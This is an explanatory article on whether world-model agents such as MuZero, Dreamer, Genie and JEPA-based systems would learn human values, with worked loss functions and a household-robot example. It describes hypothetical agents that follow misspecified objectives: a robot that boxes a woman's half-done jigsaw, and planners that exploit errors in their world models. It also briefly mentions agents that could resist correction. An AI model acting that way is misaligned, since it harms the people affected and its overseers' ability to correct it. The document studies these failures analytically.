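# Would agents built on world models and explicit objectives understand human values?

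## What are these agents, and what would it mean for one to understand human values?

A world-model agent is an artificial agent that chooses its actions using a learned simulator of its surroundings. Given a description of the present situation and a possible action, the simulator, or world model, predicts the situation that would follow. A separate component, the objective, scores the predicted situations, and the agent acts to score well. The idea has a long history in psychology, control engineering and robotics. Its best-known modern forms are MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at superhuman level; Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by practising inside the world model's predictions; Genie, a DeepMind model trained on internet video to generate controllable virtual worlds; and a design that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief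 AI scientist, has promoted since 2022.

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text, which is full of people explaining what they want and complaining about what they got. An agent that learned from board positions or camera footage instead would lack those examples. Whether it would still come to understand human values is an open question. It is hard to answer because "understand" covers several abilities, and an agent could have some without the others.

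### The parts of a world-model agent

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the model as a probability distribution. Put into words, it is:

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action)

The "state" here is a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation, usually a list of numbers. A perception module called the encoder computes it from camera images or other sensor readings, often together with a record of what came before. One influential early system compressed each video frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Which information is kept depends on what the model has to predict. Zidan and colleagues stress that a world model only has to represent enough for useful prediction and control, not the whole world. MuZero goes furthest in this direction, with a model that predicts reward, value and policy (which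 moves look promising) and never reconstructs the board or the screen. "Value" here means the total reward expected from a state onward and is unrelated to human values.

Under the survey's definition, a predictor is a world model only if its predictions depend on the action taken, it can run on its own output for many steps, and something downstream uses the results to make decisions. A program that only continues film clips doesn't qualify, because its predictions don't depend on any action.

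The objective is called reward when the agent maximises it and cost when the agent minimises it. Since no model can predict forever, most designs add a critic, a trained module that estimates how much cost or reward will follow from a given state. A planner then searches through possible action sequences. For each one, it adds up the cost of the predicted states and the critic's estimate of the cost after the last of them. It then chooses the sequence with the lowest total.

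Real systems combine these parts differently. Dreamer replaces the run-time search with a policy, a rule for acting that is trained on imagined sequences. Genie consists of a video encoder, a dynamics model and an interface for actions, so whoever puts an agent in its world has to supply the objective. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's proposal in six modules. The proposed system includes all the parts above, plus a short-term memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to the task. An agent of this kind, which searches at run time for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, is called an objective-driven agent.

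### One decision, from camera to gripper

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table. The table holds four plates, a glass of wine and a jigsaw puzzle that is two-thirds done, and a woman is bending over the puzzle. The robot's designers have set a penalty of 10 for each object still on the table at the end (the puzzle counts as one), 50 for each breakage and 1 for each trip to the next room.

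In LeCun's scheme, the configurator first primes perception to extract the information relevant to the task, which is only a small part of any scene. For table-clearing, that means the positions, weights and fragility of objects, and the woman's arms, because they might get in the way, but probably not her expression. The encoder then turns the camera image into a latent state that represents the relevant information.

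The planner then proposes action sequences, and the world model predicts the outcome of each. Sweeping everything into a tub would take one trip, but the model predicts a 90% chance of breaking the glass, so the expected cost is 45 plus 1, or 46. Carrying the dishes out in two trips and leaving the puzzle has a cost of 12, with 2 for the trips and 10 for the object left behind. Carrying out the dishes, then pushing the puzzle into its box and taking it away, has a cost of 3. If the model can predict only as far as the end of the first trip, the critic estimates the remaining cost. The planner picks the third plan because its cost is lowest.

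The robot performs only the first action of the plan, reaching for the nearest plate, then takes a new image and repeats the cycle. LeCun's version also runs this loop on two levels. The upper level plans coarse steps (dishes out, table bare), and each step becomes a condition that the lower level must meet when planning the arm's movements. The planner repeats the planning for several draws of a random variable that represents the different ways events could go, such as the woman reaching for her wine just as the gripper arrives or staying bent over the puzzle.

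Nothing malfunctioned in this example, yet the puzzle ended up in pieces. Errors in the world model can cause further harm. If the model had wrongly predicted that the glass would survive the sweep, that plan would have had a cost of 1 and the agent would have chosen it. Zidan and colleagues describe how, more generally, long imagined sequences drift away from reality and an agent that optimises against them ends up exploiting the errors.

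### Predicting people, reading their goals, knowing what they value

The robot did model the woman, in a sense, because it forecast where her arms would be. This is behaviour prediction, which means forecasting what a person will do, with or without representing why. After enough evenings in the house, the forecasts could become very good. The robot might predict that every twenty seconds or so her hand will go to the box, hover, come back with a piece and try it in two or three places, and it could use that prediction alone to keep its gripper out of her way. It could predict all of this from the rhythm of her movements, much as one can predict a windscreen wiper.

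Goal attribution is representing what a particular person is trying to achieve, here that she wants to complete the puzzle. This changes a model's predictions when something disturbs the routine. If a piece falls under the sofa, a model that represents her goal predicts that she will kneel and look for it, while a model that has learned only the rhythm of her movements still predicts that her hand will move to the box.

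It can be hard to tell from a model's predictions whether it represents a person's goal or only a script, a sequence of events that tend to follow one another. Meta AI illustrates long-range prediction with a cook making crêpes, who will predictably fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, ladle batter into a pan, flip the crêpe and start again. Although "making crêpes" sounds like a goal, a model could store it as a script and still make every one of those forecasts correctly. Even very high accuracy on ordinary footage therefore wouldn't show that the model represents the cook's goal. To test that, one would have to take away the milk and see whether the model predicts that the cook will go to a neighbour for some.

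Suppose the robot also has goal attribution, so its model correctly represents that the woman is working towards a finished puzzle. If she went to make tea, a robot built to help with whatever goals it detects would sit down and finish it. Most people who do jigsaws would be annoyed, and the robot couldn't predict that from her goal alone. It lacks value understanding, which is the ability to tell which outcomes people would endorse or object to, including in unfamiliar situations. The unfamiliar situations are the most important part of that definition, because a robot could learn to leave jigsaws alone without learning anything broader about people. If it also left alone a half-sorted stamp collection, and a row of pebbles that a child had arranged in an order only the child understood, it would have learned something about people. The robot would also have to cope with people who disagree,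 such as the husband who wants the table for breakfast.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) includes a photograph of a diver in mid-air, a purely physical example of the same gap between prediction and evaluation. Oh points out that a human observer infers the pool below the frame, expects the splash, guesses that the judges will give a high score, and immediately sees that the same dive would be a catastrophe without water. A good video model could predict the splash, and if the pool were empty, it could render the fall onto concrete frame by frame. But "catastrophe" is an evaluation, and a model can predict both endings perfectly without representing one as worse than the other.

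An agent can also understand values without being motivated by them. Suppose the robot has full value understanding, so that one could read from its latent state that the woman will be upset to find her puzzle in the box. The cost function still counts only objects, breakages and trips, so the plan still has a cost of 3 and the robot still carries it out. Oh describes separating world knowledge from objectives as one of the main attractions of world models, because the agent learns once how the world works and designers can then give it new goals without retraining the model. This is useful to engineers, but it also means that knowledge about people doesn't affect the robot's choices until the objective refers to it. A robot whose objective was to upset the woman as efficiently as possible could use the same knowledge.

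Some agents separate the world model from the objective less cleanly than others. MuZero's model learns only what bears on reward, value and policy, so the objective determines what the latent state contains. Nothing in training pushes the model to represent a human preference that never affects the reward. With the wrong objective, such an agent would lack the understanding of human values as well as the motivation to act on them.

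### What text supplies and other data may not

Language models learn much of this knowledge as a by-product of predicting text. Suppose a story contains the words "when I came back he had put my jigsaw away in its box, and I was". A model trained to predict the next word does better if it gives "furious" a higher probability than "delighted". The training data is full of complaints, apologies, advice columns, court judgments, product reviews and novels, and a model that captures what people mind, how much they mind it, and what excuses they accept will predict such text better than one that does not. The training objective doesn't have to mention values, because the people who wrote the text were constantly evaluating things and saying so.

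Learning from text has limits, because people write down what strikes them as worth recording, and some groups write far more than others. A model may also be able to continue an angry narrator's sentence without reliably grasping what people would endorse in a case nobody has described. Nor does predicting a reaction motivate a system to take it into account. A model that can predict "furious" can be part of a system that puts the jigsaw away anyway. Still, the training signal pushes models toward understanding human values across nearly the whole range of human concerns.

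A Go position holds no such signal, only stones and, at most, traces of an opponent's plans for them. A robot's sensor stream does contain people, but as moving shapes whose relevance depends on the task, as with the woman's arms. Much video shows people pursuing goals and reacting to one another, and some of their likes and dislikes are plainly visible. But people often react later, in words, or off camera. The woman comes back with her tea, looks at the bare table and leaves the room. A model can predict this footage by getting her posture right for a few seconds, without the explanation she gives her sister on the phone that evening.

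Eric Xing, president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, makes the case for world models with a comparison to swimming, which nobody learns from theory alone. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports it alongside the launch of a model that takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates video of what may happen next. Xing is right about swimming. The comparison works in the other direction too, though: one could watch ten thousand hours of swimmers and not learn which of them were there because a doctor had told them to be. (PAN 2 itself takes its actions in words, so the line between the two kinds of training is already less than sharp.)

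A system trained on video might still learn what people want. People's aims might be what makes their movements predictable, in which case a good predictor would have to learn them. Or they might be among the things a model learns to leave out. AMI Labs, the company LeCun now chairs, describes its models in a text that Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reposted as learning abstract representations while "ignoring unpredictable details". Whether a model learns a person's reasons or ignores them depends on the training objective and the data, and the designers may not know the answer in advance.

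### How things stand in late 2026

The most capable general agents still have language models at their core, which LeCun considers a mistake. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) covers a lecture in which he called such systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He argued that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, which might make them dangerous. He also said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

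Investors have still backed the alternative heavily. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In November the chipmaker AMD completed its all-share purchase of World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company for simulated 3D environments. The deal was worth about $8.2 billion when it was announced, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). General Intuition, which trains models on recordings of video games, raised more than $650 million within a year, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. But Fortune (2026) noted in June that near-term applications were less apparent than those of AI coding tools.

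The technology is improving quickly from a low base. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents an agent built on LeCun's joint-embedding approach, which predicts in latent space instead of reconstructing pixels. The agent plans by sampling actions and scoring them with its learned dynamics. Its success rate was 89.7% on contact-rich tasks, up from 28.6% for earlier agents of the same type, and 46.2% on long-horizon tasks, up from 10.9%. It still fails more than half of its long tasks and is some way from being able to run a household, but such agents are already capable enough that it is worth asking what they learn about people.

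The first question is whether training would lead agents of this kind to model human preferences at all. If it would not, the second is whether designers can compensate with guardrail objectives, which are hand-written cost terms or constraints meant to rule out harmful plans. How much time there is to find out depends partly on whether such an agent would understand people's values before it could resist their corrections.

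LeCun's design allows for guardrails, since its hard-wired cost can include penalties for breaking behavioural constraints. In its funding statement, which the Singapore Economic Development Board quotes, AMI promises planning "under real-world constraints, with an emphasis on safety and reliability", but it does not specify what the constraints would cover. For the robot at the table, a designer could add a cost of 100 for dismantling a jigsaw. The plan that cost 3 would then cost 103, so the robot would leave the puzzle where it is, but the rule would not protect the stamp collection.

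## What do the training objectives of Dreamer, Genie and JEPA lead a model to represent?

A penalty for dismantling jigsaws can only work if the robot's latent state represents the thing on the table as a jigsaw. The loss, the number that training reduces, mostly determines what a latent state represents. Information that doesn't affect the loss is kept only by chance.

A four-second clip is enough to compare the three designs. A man stands at a kitchen counter with a kettle in his left hand. A full cup of coffee is in front of him, with an empty cup behind it. He reaches past the full cup with his right hand and picks up the empty one. The clip shows his sleeve, the steam and the path of his hand. A viewer can guess from the kettle that he wants to pour himself a drink. The clip doesn't show that the coffee belongs to his wife, who would mind if he took it.

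Knowing what he wants might reduce a predictor's log loss on this clip by 0.64 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Suppose that across all training clips with a full and an empty cup, hands reach for each half the time. A predictor that gives each cup 50% has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One that has also learned that people holding kettles want empty cups might give the empty cup 95%, and its loss would be 0.05 nats. This reduction occurs only once in a clip that, at ordinary web resolution, contains some 80 frames of 230,400 pixels each.

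### Dreamer: redraw the frame, forecast the code

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, set out the losses of Dreamer's third version. An encoder turns each frame into a code, a recurrent network keeps a running memory of past codes and actions, and a dynamics predictor guesses the next code from the memory alone, before the frame arrives. At every time step the world model minimises:

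loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss is −ln p(frame) − ln p(reward) − ln p(episode continues), with each probability computed from the memory and the current code. The dynamics loss measures how far the predicted code was from the code the encoder then produced, as a KL divergence in nats between two probability distributions. The representation loss is the same quantity, but it adjusts the encoder instead of the predictor, so that the codes become easier to predict.

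The decoder redraws the same frame that the code was computed from, so the code only has to record what is there now, such as the hand beside the empty cup and the blue of the sleeve, without forecasting anything. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant without reconstruction, points out that reconstruction forces everything in the observation to pass through the hidden state. If the code leaves out the sleeve's colour, the loss rises in every frame where the sleeve appears. But a pixel-based loss weights things by their area and contrast, so the wall behind the man contributes far more to it than the look on his face.

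His choice of cup affects the dynamics loss, because a model that predicts the hand will go to the empty cup will also predict the coming codes better. Hafner and colleagues weaken this incentive somewhat by holding the dynamics loss constant whenever it would fall below 1 nat, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss. An even choice between two cups adds 0.69 nats, so if nothing else in that time step were unpredictable, training wouldn't teach the model to anticipate it. Usually the scene contains enough other unpredictability to bring the total above 1 nat, and then anticipating the choice lowers the loss. The representation loss also weakly trains the encoder to leave out whatever the model can't predict.

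Dreamer's policy, called the actor, and its critic learn from imagined codes instead of pictures. Starting from a stored frame, the world model and the actor generate 16 steps of these codes, with a predicted reward for each. The critic learns to predict the return, the sum of future rewards with each step discounted by a factor of 0.997. The actor learns to make an action more probable when its return is higher than the critic's estimate, and gets a small bonus for varying its choices. As with the jigsaw, a robot rewarded only for a clear counter would learn to remove both cups, along with any coffee in them.

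Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer on 14 tasks, blocking either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the representation. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Dreamer's latent state can therefore represent the man, his hand and both cups even when the reward ignores them, whereas MuZero's loss has no term that would make its latent state represent them.

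*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns in stages. A tokeniser first learns to compress and reconstruct video. Its loss is the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in a vision network's features. The researchers then freeze the tokeniser and train a dynamics model on its codes. The dynamics model receives the past codes, the actions and a noisy code for the present frame, and it minimises the squared distance between its reconstruction and the clean code.

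When the noise is heavy, the corrupted code contains almost no information about where the hand is, so the model has to rely on context. Knowing about the kettle would help most in these cases, but they also count least in the loss. The weight rises from 0.1 for pure noise to 1.0 for a clean code, because under heavy noise the best answer is close to an average and the researchers thought the model could learn little from it.

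Whether the model receives actions as input probably matters more. Dreamer 4 learned the game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of people playing it, with their mouse and keyboard inputs recorded, and its dynamics model receives those inputs. It has to predict what the screen will show after the player turns left, but not that the player will turn left. If the kitchen clip came with recordings of the man's arm movements, the input would include his choice of cup, and the saving of 0.64 nats would shrink to roughly zero. Representing a person's reasons doesn't improve a model's predictions if the model already receives that person's actions. A household robot's model receives the robot's own actions, but it still has to predict the actions of the man in front of it from the picture.

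Video without action labels restores some of the incentive, since the model then has to cover everything the player might do next. Hafner and colleagues found that adding action labels to just 100 of the 2,541 hours of video brought 85% of the improvement gained from labeling all of it on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. They hope that world models will eventually learn mostly from web video, which has no action labels.

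The design otherwise keeps purposes out of the world model. The agent receives a label for its current task, but the label can't influence the predicted future, which is supposed to depend on actions alone. The researchers also didn't train the dynamics model on the hand-picked sample of successful play, because that would have made its predictions too optimistic. An earlier Minecraft model called Oasis illustrates the danger. After a player had placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of the game's mechanics. Oasis also seems to have learned what builders are usually trying to make, without being able to separate that from what their actions cause. This is a fault in a simulator, but goal attribution requires knowing what builders are trying to make.

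Human behaviour enters Dreamer 4 through its policy. The policy first learns to predict what the recorded players did next, given a label for the task they went on to accomplish. Because the label supplies the goal, the network has little need to infer it. Reinforcement learning on imagined sequences then improves the policy, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy learned by imitation. The finished agent was the first to obtain diamonds after learning from recordings alone, and did so in 0.7% of its hour-long games.

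### Genie: the choice becomes an input

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of the model on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games, with no action labels. Its tokeniser learns to reconstruct the video from discrete tokens, using a vocabulary of 1,024 codes. The frames measured only 160 by 90 pixels. At that size, most facial expressions in footage of a kitchen would be lost before training began.

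A second component, the latent action model, infers the missing actions. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarises the change between them as one of eight codes, which carries at most three bits. Its decoder has to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code. Lowering the loss therefore requires the code to capture whatever change alters the picture most and can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game this is usually the player's move. Bruce and colleagues report that each code had a consistent effect across scenes, and they compare learning what the codes do to learning the buttons on a new controller.

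The third component, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame's tokens. It minimises a cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(correct token | earlier tokens, latent actions)

During training, the researchers randomly hide between half and all of Genie's input tokens so the model can't just copy them. When someone uses Genie, their choice of one of the eight action codes at each step replaces the latent action encoder.

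In the kitchen clip, the encoder would receive the frame in which the hand has begun to move past the full cup, and could pick a code meaning "hand forward". The dynamics model would then generate the hand moving forward. So the predictor is given the man's decision, as in Dreamer 4, although here the encoder infers it from the video because no action was recorded. The model can become very good at predicting what a reach looks like without learning which reach he is likely to make. Training does put some pressure on the decoder to infer his choice, because anything it can work out from the earlier frames leaves more of the three bits free for other changes. A decoder that could infer from the kettle where the hand was going would have a lower loss.

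Three bits per frame also can't describe what everyone in a clip is doing. If a clip shows two people and the camera moves, the code would presumably describe the camera's motion, since panning changes nearly every pixel. The dynamics model would then have to predict what both people do from context. Which people training pushes such a model to understand may therefore depend on an incidental detail like who held the camera.

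Later versions of Genie are far more capable, and their losses may differ from the original model's. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* dates Genie 2 to December 2024. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a model that turns a text prompt into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. The model is autoregressive, meaning it generates each frame from the previous ones, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Hafner and colleagues describe its controls as camera movements and one general "interact" button, so the model has to predict what any people in the scene do. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that it does not yet reliably simulate interactions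 between several agents. Because Genie 3 responds to text, its training must have connected video with words rather than using pixels alone.

### JEPA: the target can change too

LeCun rejects the prediction of pixels altogether. In the interview that LeCun and Manyika (2026) published as *Learning Abstractions* in the journal *Dædalus*, he argues that no one knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames, and that much of what happens next isn't determined by anything in the input. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead encodes both the present and the future and predicts the second encoding from the first. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a particularly simple version, where z is the encoder's output (the embedding):

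prediction loss = ‖predictor(z now, action) − z next‖²

Without a decoder, nothing in the training requires the representation to keep the sleeve's colour. The target is also produced by the network being trained, so the network can reduce the error either by predicting better or by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, called representation collapse, the encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame. The loss is then zero, but the representation contains no information about the frames.

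Researchers have found several remedies. V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA, predicts the embeddings of hidden patches. The targets come from a second encoder, which is a slowly updated average of the first and is not trained directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that such methods do not in general minimise any well-defined objective, so strictly speaking we cannot say exactly what V-JEPA is trained to minimise. Other teams freeze an already trained encoder, so its earlier training determines what the model can represent. A third approach adds terms to the loss that force the embeddings to vary. One such system needed seven loss terms, which made it hard to tune.

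LeWorldModel adds only one term to its prediction loss, called SIGReg, with a weight of 0.1. SIGReg pushes the distribution of the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which is bell-shaped and equally wide in every direction. It projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and applies a statistical test of normality along each. The model has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. Maes and colleagues could decode physical quantities from its latent space.

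The encoder's outputs therefore have to vary, but the objective doesn't specify what they vary with. One coordinate of the embedding could stand for which cup the man will be holding two seconds from now, with +1 for the empty cup and −1 for the full one. If the predictor can't tell which cup it will be, the squared error averages 1. If it has learned about kettles and is right 95% of the time, the error falls to 0.19. But the encoder could instead use the coordinate for something steadier, such as the position of the toaster, where the error is close to zero. The embedding would then show that the man has a cup in his hand, but not which cup.

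Dreamer 4 and Genie can't lower their loss by leaving hard-to-predict details out of their codes, because the frame has to be reconstructed from those codes. Dreamer 3 does train its codes to be more predictable, but only at a tenth of the weight, and its reconstruction loss favors keeping the details. If a pixel predictor can't anticipate the man's choice, its loss stays higher, so it still has an incentive to understand him, even if that incentive is small compared with everything else in the picture. A JEPA can instead leave his choice out of its representation. Whose coffee it is doesn't affect the loss of either kind of model unless something later in the footage depends on it.

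LeCun had hoped that a system trained to predict video would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He says in the interview that inanimate objects obey fairly simple laws, but "animated objects are much more difficult to predict." His example of a good abstraction is the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule's position and velocity. If human choices are like the movements of molecules, a well-trained JEPA will leave them out by design.

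They may not be like that. LeCun also wants JEPAs arranged in levels, with the higher ones discarding more detail to predict further ahead, and he notes that nobody would describe his conversation with Manyika in quantum field theory "instead of, say, psychology". The movements of the man's fingers are hard to predict more than a moment ahead, but his wish for a drink lasts until he has had one. For a model that predicts five minutes ahead, that wish might be the most useful information in the clip, and an encoder trained to keep what is predictable would probably keep it. LeWorldModel predicts one frame at a time, and over such a short interval the hand's current motion is nearly all a predictor needs. How much a JEPA learns about people may depend more on how far ahead it has to predict and how much information its embedding can hold than on the principle of discarding detail.

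### The LeJEPA theorem and the robot arm

For a long time, researchers had only intuition about whether a JEPA keeps the right information. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a result about LeJEPA, which combines SIGReg with a loss that pulls together the embeddings of two related views, such as two nearby video frames. They assume that the world consists of hidden variables, such as positions and angles, which an unknown process turns into images. The encoder receives only the images. It succeeds if its output is a rotation or reflection of the hidden variables, because a linear formula can then recover each variable.

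The theorem holds under strict conditions. The variables must be independent of one another and follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same statistics in both views. Between one view and the next, each variable must change according to:

new value = ρ × old value + √(1 − ρ²) × Gaussian noise

The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much persists. The world has N variables, and the encoder must have exactly N outputs, which must also be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues show that the loss then can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N and reaches this minimum only if the encoder has recovered the variables up to rotation or reflection.

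This is because distorting the variables makes them less predictable. Any function of Gaussian variables is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree d has a correlation of ρ to the power d between the two views. If ρ is 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part about 0.73. An encoder that distorts the variables therefore lowers the correlation and raises its loss. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, the encoder recovered them almost perfectly. A converse theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, constant statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. In a Gaussian world, an encoder whose loss is close to ideal makes only small errors.

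Klindt and colleagues then tried the method on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm, whose hidden variables are the shoulder and wrist angles. They trained one encoder on Gaussian-distributed poses that changed according to the formula, and another on 10,000 episodes in which a trained reinforcement-learning agent steered the arm towards targets. They measured how well each encoder recovered the angles by R², the share of variance that a linear formula explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The R² for predicting the embedding from the true angles was about 0.95 for the Gaussian data at high ρ, and never above 0.5 for the goal-directed data.

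That comparison makes the goal-directed encoder look worse than it was. A planner needs the reverse, to recover the angles from the embedding, and R² for that reached about 0.8 for both joints when the paired frames were eight steps apart. With consecutive frames, the encoder recovered the shoulder angle fairly well (0.71) and the wrist angle not at all. The experimenters also tested both encoders on Gaussian-distributed poses, some of which were rare in the goal-directed encoder's training data. That data also broke several conditions at once. The agent preferred two extreme wrist positions, the joints moved at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a full half-circle, where the angle wraps round. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the lower scores.

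Footage of people breaks the same conditions because people have purposes. Hands spend much of their time near cups and little near the ceiling, so their positions are far from Gaussian. The position of the man's hand depends on where the empty cup is, because he wants it, so the variables aren't independent either. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a JEPA trained on home video will recover even the physical layout of the kitchen in a tidy form. An R² of 0.8 is still a good deal of information, though, and the JEPA could capture the layout without the guarantee.

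We can learn even less from the result about whether an encoder would recover what someone wants. The data contained no people, and the variables were two angles. The experimenters also redrew every frame with the target in the same place to keep it from confounding the results, so the images gave no clue to what the arm had been reaching for in a given episode. A goal could in principle be one of the hidden variables, but only if the image reveals it. The kettle reveals something about the man's goal, but the clip contains no sign of his wife's claim to the coffee.

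When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer outputs than there were hidden variables, it kept as many variables as it had room for and largely lost the rest, rather than blurring them all slightly. All the variables in that test were equally persistent, and the researchers leave open which ones survive. If persistence varied, the formula for the minimum loss suggests that an encoder short of room would do best to drop the least persistent variables first, since a variable with ρ at 0.99 adds 0.02 to the loss and one with ρ at 0.3 adds 1.4. A person's lasting aims would then be more likely to survive than their momentary choices, provided that the aims were visible.

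The paper also recommends training on data from exploration that resembles a random walk. A robot arm can easily supply such data, but nobody could film people in a kitchen reaching for cups at random. Even if somebody did, the people's movements would not reflect any wishes for a model to learn.

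## How can AlphaZero and MuZero plan at superhuman level without a model of humans?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, was trained without any human data. It started with the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights, and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics later disputed the conditions of the match, but even under those conditions Stockfish was far stronger than any human player.

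### Self-play and tree search

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move, which is a guess at how good the move will turn out to be, and a value v, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). AlphaZero improves on these quick estimates with a tree search, which tries several hundred short continuations, called simulations, before every move.

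Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a formula for "promising" that is approximately:

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average result so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the probability the network gave it. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried a capture 80 times, with a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.6, so the capture scores 0.59. It has tried a quiet rook move only 4 times, with a Q of 0.55 and a P of 0.1, so it scores 0.80. The next simulation therefore follows the rook move.

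When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the average value of each move that led there. A good result for one side counts as a bad result for the other. After the last simulation, AlphaZero converts the visit counts into move probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move.

Every second move in AlphaZero's search tree belongs to the opponent, and AlphaZero chooses those moves with the same network and formula it uses for its own. So in a sense it models its opponent as a copy of itself. That model is accurate in training, because AlphaZero plays both sides, but it is wrong when the opponent is human.

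When a game ends with result z, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term makes the value match the result, the second makes the network's move probabilities match the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves by imitating it, and a better network improves the next search. Silver and colleagues repeated this for 700,000 training steps, using 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the games.

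AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings this way and played them often, without any human games to learn from. It found the same openings as people did because the moves are good.

### What MuZero's model can leave out

AlphaZero still needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. MuZero learns a model for this instead. An encoder turns the current position into a latent state. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and produces a reward and the next latent state. A prediction function computes move probabilities and a value from any latent state. Tree search then runs on latent states instead of board positions.

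To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stored game, encode one position and feed in the next five actions that the program really took. At each step k they compare the model's predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to 5

Training compares MuZero's predicted policy with the search's move probabilities. It compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and in Atari games with the rewards of the next several steps plus an estimate of later rewards. No term in the loss compares the latent state with the board. The model doesn't have to stop at checkmate, because the search can continue past the end of the game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

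This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceed it in Go. In Go, it planned as well as a program with a perfect simulator, even when it had ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second it had in training. It beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) explains why such a sparse model can work. Planning algorithms improve their estimates by Bellman updates, which replace the estimated value of a state with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates. A planner restricted to that set can use either model, even if one of them barely resembles the world.

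Suppose an agent of this type controlled the household robot and received a reward of 1 for each plate it took to the kitchen, with a discount of 0.9 per trip. Two plates are left. In state A, the woman at the table is cheerful. In state B, she has just had bad news and is sitting with her face in her hands.

| Training target | State A: she is cheerful | State B: she is in distress |
|---|---|---|
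| Reward for carrying a plate | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Value (1 + 0.9 × 1) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Best action | carry | carry |

The targets are the same in both columns however many steps the model looks ahead, so an encoder that records only "two plates left" reaches the lowest possible prediction error. Telling A from B wouldn't reduce that error, and if it took extra weights, it would slightly increase the last term of the loss. Even if the encoding kept some trace of her posture, the predicted rewards and values would be equal, so the robot would plan as if the two states were identical.

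Her distress would matter if it affected the reward. If people in distress tended to hold on to their plate, the robot could collect only one, and the value of B would fall to 1. A model that merged the two states would predict 1.45 for both and be wrong by 0.45 each time, so training would separate them. The model would then need to represent a fact about both people and plates, namely that people with their faces in their hands keep their plates.

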